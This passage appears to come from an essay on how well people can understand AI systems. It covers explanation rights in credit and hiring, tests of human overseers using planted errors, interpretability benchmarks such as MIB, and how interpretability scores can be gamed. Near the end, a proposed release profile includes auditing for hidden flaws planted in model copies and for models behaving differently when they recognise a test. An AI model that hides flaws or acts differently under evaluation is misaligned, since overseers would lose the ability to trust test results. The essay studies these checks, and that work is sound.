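Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on length of employment (10) and debts (7). Compared with everyone, the applicant lost the most on income (10) and debts (8). A lender whose letter gives two reasons could therefore list either pair, depending on which comparison it uses. The first pair would encourage the applicant to stay in the same job, and the second to look for a better-paid one.

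In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce these rules, issued a circular saying that lenders can't refuse to give specific reasons on the grounds that their algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough if the real reason was different. Circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw its guidance, as it did with 67 documents on various subjects in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the circulars were withdrawn. If April were in the United States, she could not use this duty against an employer, because it covers credit, not jobs.

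### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Who should understand | Ability | Target | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (literacy) | Staff | None specified | AI systems they use | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The company using the system | Recognising and assessing | Outputs and overall accuracy | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers | Recognising, assessing and intervening | The system in use | Postponed |
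| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Assessing | One decision | Formally applies, but doubtful for existing systems |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | Assessing, in order to contest | One automated decision | Applies |
| US Regulation B | The refused borrower | Recognising the main reasons | One refusal | Applies |

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to predict what a system will do with a new case, although a manager who understood its limitations could predict some of its mistakes. The rules entitle April to an explanation of one decision, but not to know how the system treats women and men in general. She would need someone like Sam, or a public body, to find that out. The amended AI Act lets national authorities that enforce equality law ask for documentation about high-risk systems, but providers don't yet have to produce much of it.

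### How a court could check

A court can test an explanation more easily than it can test an overseer. An expert could check whether the explanation is faithful by entering April's application again without the gap and seeing whether the score changes as the company said it would. The court could check whether it is intelligible by having people read it and say which of April's data the company used. Lawyers might object that the right belongs to April rather than to an average reader, but a company can hardly know in advance what each applicant will understand.

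The overseer is harder to test, and companies tend to offer documents as evidence. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show that the manager has authority, but not competence. Records of how often the manager departed from the ranking are only slightly better, since rare overrides could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is paying attention.

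Inspectors could question the manager. The European Parliament and Council have given the EU's AI Office the power to ask staff for explanations during inspections, but only for systems it supervises directly. A manager could memorise the instructions beforehand, so an inspector should also ask about new cases.

A better test would mix wrong rankings with correct ones and check which the manager overrides. Suppose a regulator plants 10 wrong rankings and requires the manager to catch at least 7. A manager who usually catches only half of such errors would still pass 17% of the time, and one who usually catches 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 40 planted errors and a pass mark of 28, those chances fall to about 1% and 4%. The regulator would also have to limit how many correct rankings the manager may override, or a manager who rejected everything would pass.

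This test would work best for clear mistakes, such as a résumé with a missing page. The regulator could not plant subtle errors with much confidence, because nobody knows for certain which applicant would have done the job best. A manager who shared the system's bias against career gaps might also pass easily.

Testing several managers would help show who had broken the rules. If twenty suitable managers read the instructions and nearly all missed the planted errors, the provider would struggle to claim that people can oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. If the others caught the errors and April's manager did not, the company would more likely be at fault, for choosing the wrong person or training them badly.

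## Whether one measure could serve every use

A regulator could test a manager by planting errors, and test April's letter by showing it to a panel of readers. But each test needs its own pass mark, and neither would help a company decide whether to release a chatbot. A single score for how well people understood each model, like the energy rating on a fridge, would be simpler. It would mean the same thing for every user and every use.

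### The case for a common score

A fixed score would let researchers compare their methods with each other and with earlier results. The sharp rise in Cammarata's percentage of interpretable neurons may partly reflect a new standard for what counts as interpretable. Different methods are also hard to compare. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a network's activity, circuits by whether they reproduce a behaviour, and steering by how much it changes the output, even though people can use all three to steer a model.

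A common score would also give researchers something to aim at. Orgad and colleagues note that in most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on established tests, and that those tests have become harder over time, as when image recognition moved from handwritten digits to photographs. Interpretability has no comparable measure of progress, so a researcher can publish a method without showing that it beats anything. Barez and colleagues complain that some papers report only carefully selected examples and leave out comparisons with simple alternatives. A common test would make this harder because someone else would choose the examples.

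For April, the attraction is that the law would name the score, so the company could not pick a criterion that suited it.

A single measure would also give regulators a number to write into their rules. Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to understand a system's relevant limitations but doesn't specify how well. A speed limit ignores the driver's skill and the car's brakes, and it is sometimes too strict for a good driver on an empty road, but everybody knows whether they have broken it. A crude score might likewise protect April better than an excellent criterion if courts can enforce only the score.

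These are good arguments for common tests, but they don't show that anyone should add the results together. Barez and colleagues want standard evaluation, yet they propose five kinds of measurement and write that "no single dimension suffices". Orgad and colleagues also want a shared framework, but they would judge research by the actions it makes possible, which differ between audiences.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

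The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a public attempt at common tests for the field. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, hoped it would set lasting standards, and described a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important". They considered it important to locate things inside a model. In one competition, entrants look for the smallest set of connections that can do a task. In the other, they look for where a model represents a particular intermediate step. The tasks include adding two-digit numbers, answering school science questions and completing the sentence about Mary, John and the shop.

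The second competition uses swapping tests. Suppose an entrant says that certain activity in the model represents the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The testers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace that activity with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the entrant is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The entrant's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

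Existing methods did very well on some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions about the colour of a box. They did badly on addition, where even the best location passed only 65% of swaps in one model and 44% in another, which Mueller and colleagues regard as no better than chance. The methods may have missed the carried one, or the models may add in some other way, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations. The benchmark also found that the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, were no better than ordinary neurons for this purpose.

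For the competition about connections, MIB starts from a circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than a particular wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with every part removed. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 for nothing. A circuit with an m of 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. Another circuit leaves out some parts that pull the model towards the wrong answer, so its m is 5.2 and its faithfulness is 1.3.

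Someone looking for the parts that help the model would prefer the circuit with 1.3, while someone trying to explain everything the model does would prefer the one with 0.95, because that pull does affect the full model. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both purposes, so they split it into two scores. One rewards high values, and the other penalises any departure from 1. Even for a common benchmark, they could not reduce this one property of a circuit to a single number without favouring one purpose over the other.

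*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which four teams submitted ten methods. For finding circuits, one team did especially well on one score and another team on the other, so the choice of score affected who came out ahead, and there was no clear winner overall. The organisers did not compare running times, so a method could have done well by using far more computing power.

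MIB also leaves out much of what April or a release committee would want to know. In the competition about intermediate steps, it drops every case the model gets wrong, which are the cases that worry a committee most. The largest model it tests has only 8 billion parameters. No people take part, so a high score shows that a method found the right place in a network, but not that anyone can use that finding to predict, check or repair the model.

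### Two tools and three users

Suppose two tools explain the hiring system, and testers measure how much each helps people predict the system's rankings, detect its errors and repair it. Tool A scores 90 out of 100 on prediction, 50 on error detection and 40 on repair. Tool B scores 60, 80 and 50. If the three tests count equally, B has the higher overall score, 63.3 to 60. But a careers consultant mainly needs to predict rankings. With weights of 0.6 for prediction and 0.2 for each of the others, A scores higher, 72 to 62.

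| Whose needs the weights reflect | Prediction | Error detection | Repair | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's in particular | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 60 | 63.3 |
| Careers consultant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 62 |
| Hiring manager | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56 | 70 |
| Developer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 52 | 58 |

The consultant should choose A, and the manager and the developer should choose B. No choice of weights is neutral between them. If the weights for prediction, error detection and repair are p, e and r, A's total minus B's is

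30p − 30e − 10r

so A comes first only if 3p is greater than 3e + r. Whoever sets the weights decides whether the official winner is the consultant's tool or the other two people's.

Even equal weights can favor one tool over another, because the result depends on how the testers divide up the tests. Suppose they replace the prediction test with two, one on typical applications and one on altered ones, and each tool scores the same on both as it did on the original. With equal weights on the four tests, A now scores (90 + 90 + 50 + 40)/4 = 67.5 and B scores (60 + 60 + 80 + 50)/4 = 62.5, so A has overtaken B although neither tool has changed.

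A total would do no harm if one tool were best at everything, because that tool would win under any weights. It would do little harm if tools that were good for one ability were nearly always good for the others. But in the experiment with New York apartments, showing people a model's workings improved their predictions and worsened their error detection. One experiment doesn't show how often tools help with one ability but not another. Researchers could find out by measuring all three abilities for many tools. Until they do, a total may leave out information that a user needs.

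### When the score becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts this observation and Marilyn Strathern's more general version, now called Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, if inspectors judge schools by a spelling test of 50 published words, pupils will learn those 50 words.

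The risk in choosing tools by their scores depends on the errors in the measure. A tool's score is its true quality plus some error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing the highest scores still works if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. Suppose 995 of 1,000 tools have accurate scores between 40 and 90, and the other five are useless but score 99 by exploiting a flaw in the test. Someone who adopts the top 500 gets 495 good tools, but someone who adopts only the top five gets nothing of value. A universal measure would be especially vulnerable to such exploits because every company and researcher would be trying to get the highest score.

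Several interpretability scores have exploitable flaws. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined a common way to score descriptions of features. A language model describes when a feature is active, then uses the description to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the scores were similar for both.

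The descriptions of the random networks were often true. One feature was active at the word "trainers" and another at "small", and a description that mentions the word will predict the feature well. This shows only that the network treats the same word in much the same way each time, which it does without any training. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word with fresh random noise, the scores fell to about chance. They also found that counting how many different words activate a feature did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In later layers, features of trained networks respond to a wider range of words than those of random networks, which mostly respond to one or a few. The difference between the scores was also clearer in small networks, so the scores are still useful in some cases.

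The swapping tests have a similar weakness if researchers allow very flexible translations between a network's activity and an algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that, with such translations, untrained networks passed over 80% of swaps, and that near-perfect translations existed for untrained language models on the task about Mary and John, which MIB also uses. The obvious way to raise a score on MIB's leaderboard is therefore to use more flexible translations. One team did so in the contest that Arad and colleagues describe, and for one model, the average share of successful swaps for the continent a city is on rose from 75% to 83% or 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that the most flexible method could find things that are not in the model. A simpler version, with less freedom to do this, did about as well, which is mildly reassuring.

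Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested partly random autoencoders instead of random networks. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features and when each one is active. They fixed one of these at random values, or kept the features close to random starting points, and trained the rest as usual. If the standard scores measured what an autoencoder had learned, the fully trained versions should have scored much higher.

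| What the score measures | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features reconstruct the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Whether single features pick out known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Whether changing features edits facts precisely | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores barely distinguish a fully learned set of features from a largely random one, and a buyer comparing 0.87 with 0.90 would not know that one set was largely random. The result does not show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing, because much of each partly random version was still trained, and a feature that stayed "close" to its random starting point could still turn by up to about 37 degrees.

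These results show that a score could mislead people, but not that optimizing for it did, so none of them is quite an example of Goodhart's law. Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues comes closer, because sparse autoencoders are trained to produce good reconstructions. They made artificial data by combining 3,200 known features, so they could check what the autoencoders found. In the more realistic version, all four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth found 43%. This fits Nanda's team's disappointment with reconstruction scores on real models.

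People who notice a flaw in a measure can add a correction, but the correction may also be flawed. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with another, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". On average, someone who read a label would still have about seven features to choose from. But the usual scores are calculated for each label separately, so "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for all 101. The experts had not chosen the labels to get a high score, and this collection may have more overlap than most because many of its labels concern grammar.

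McCann suggests dividing each score by the number of features with the same label, which would cut 0.95 to less than 0.01. This takes no extra work, but it counts only labels with identical wording. A developer could recover most of the score by calling one feature "plural nouns", another "nouns in the plural" and a third "words for more than one thing". McCann's better remedy is to test whether people or models can use a label to tell its feature from similar ones. This test is much harder to cheat, but it requires roughly 32 times as many judgements.

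Even a collection of tests can contain bad ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection for sparse autoencoders. On one test, an autoencoder's score got worse the more it was trained. On another, at some settings, autoencoders further from the known truth tended to score better. If regulators had averaged the six tests into an official score in 2025, a company could have improved its score by making its autoencoder worse.

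### Uses that nobody tested

People can also easily take a single score from one use and apply it to another. Suppose a chatbot has an official score of 92 for how well it is understood, based partly on how well researchers can explain its answers to questions about coloured boxes. A hospital sees the 92 in an advertisement and uses the chatbot to decide which patients to see first. Nobody there would think that questions about boxes were relevant to patients, but the advertisement doesn't mention that the score is partly based on them.

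Better questions would not entirely solve this, because, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* points out, a fixed test covers only a fixed range of situations. Staff who predicted the chatbot's answers to office workers might be very bad at predicting its answers to a frightened patient. Naming the measure more narrowly would help more than raising the score. "Staff predicted 92% of its answers to routine office requests" is less impressive than "understanding: 92", but much harder to misuse.

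### Minimums, profiles and outside tests

A defender of common standards can accept all this and give up the total score. The law could still set a minimum for every model and add tests for each use, just as all drivers have to pass a basic test and lorry drivers have to pass another.

Deciding what belongs in the minimum is difficult. If every tool had to score at least 50 on prediction, error detection and repair, tool B would pass and tool A would fail, although A is better for the consultant. The minimum should contain only what everyone needs, which is sound evidence rather than any particular ability. It could require companies to compare each tool with an untrained network or a partly random version, to report failures as well as successes, and to state which uses the tests covered. Meeting these requirements need not take much computing. Each autoencoder in the experiments by Korznikov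 and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on a single processor.

Such a minimum would rule out empty claims, but regulators would still need a pass mark for each use. Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds like these may lack any theoretical basis. That seems tolerable, because no theory favours a speed limit of 30 miles an hour over 31 either, and the limit still prevents accidents because it is roughly right.

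Another reply is to publish a profile of separate scores. Barez and colleagues propose one that covers five things: whether the parts that a method identifies as important affect the behaviour, how much of the behaviour they account for, whether the findings survive small changes such as rewording the input, whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. One measure of the last is the share of errors that people fix with the explanation minus the share they fix without it. A profile would show the consultant and the manager the same facts about tools A and B and let them choose different tools.

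Each measure in a profile can still become a target, but it is harder to cheat on several at once, and a mismatch between them can expose the cheating. In Google's accidental training run, anyone who compared the count of suspicious words with the signs of shortcuts would have known that something was wrong. The main weakness of profiles is that readers want a single figure, as Cammarata's early reviewers did, although he warns against optimising one directly. A company can also advertise its best result and omit the rest, unless a rule requires it to publish them all.

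Somebody other than the developer should also set the tests and keep them secret beforehand. MIB does part of this, since entrants can practise on public examples but get their official scores from a private set that they never see. This stops them from memorising the answers, but a method can still score well by luck. Suppose twenty equally good methods are each right 80% of the time, and the private test has 50 questions, as MIB's does for coloured boxes. The best of the twenty will typically score about 90%. If one company can enter twenty versions and publish the best result, it will seem to have made progress when it has made none. An outside tester should therefore limit attempts and replace the questions from time to time.

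### A profile for the release decision

A profile for a company deciding whether to release its language model might look like this. Outsiders would prepare the tests, and the hours are rough guesses at how long participants would work.

| What the committee needs to know | Test | What the profile reports | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff predict what the model will do? | 40 people predict its answers to new and altered requests, with and without the company's explanation | Accuracy with and without the explanation, for each kind of request | 120 |
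| Can reviewers spot bad answers? | 20 reviewers each spend a day judging answers, some of them wrong | Errors caught, and good answers rejected | 160 |
| Can auditors find a hidden flaw? | Outsiders plant flaws in 8 of 12 copies, and three auditors spend a week on each copy | Flaws found, and false alarms on the clean copies | 1,440 |
| Can developers repair the model? | Two developers spend a week on each of six planted flaws, and write down the side effects they expect | Flaws repaired, and expected and actual side effects | 480 |
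| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Two researchers spend a month suppressing this recognition and checking what else changes | Rates of misbehaviour with and without the recognition | 320 |

The profile should also list the languages, kinds of user and outside tools that the tests covered. The committee could then release the model for those uses first. It should set a minimum for each line rather than add the lines up, because predicting ordinary answers well does not make up for missing half the planted flaws.

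Barez and colleagues warn that evaluating everything is expensive, but give no figures. The work in the table comes to 2,520 hours. If outsiders need another 1,000 hours to prepare the tests and plant the flaws, and an hour costs £100, the labour costs £352,000. Training the twelve altered copies, at perhaps £10,000 each, would bring the total to about £470,000. A company that spends hundreds of millions on a model can easily afford that. The delay may be a bigger problem, because one team of three auditors would need twelve weeks to examine all the copies, and some of the tests would have to be repeated for every major update.

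More certainty would cost much more. Finding all eight flaws would be encouraging, but auditors who usually find only 69% of such flaws would still have a 5% chance of doing so (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). To show with similar confidence that they usually find at least 95%, the auditors would have to find 59 out of 59. At 120 hours per copy, the searching alone would take 7,080 hours and cost £708,000, and the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones. AI agents could do much of the searching more cheaply, but the company would have to test them on planted flaws too.

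The supplier of the hiring system could not spend £470,000 on a profile, and it wouldn't need to, because neither Sam nor the manager needs anyone to search the system for a hidden plan. Sam has to know how the system treats different groups, and could calculate the rates for each group from past applications. The manager has to be able to spot bad rankings, which a one-day test with planted errors could check. Testing twenty managers would take 160 hours of work in total and cost £16,000.
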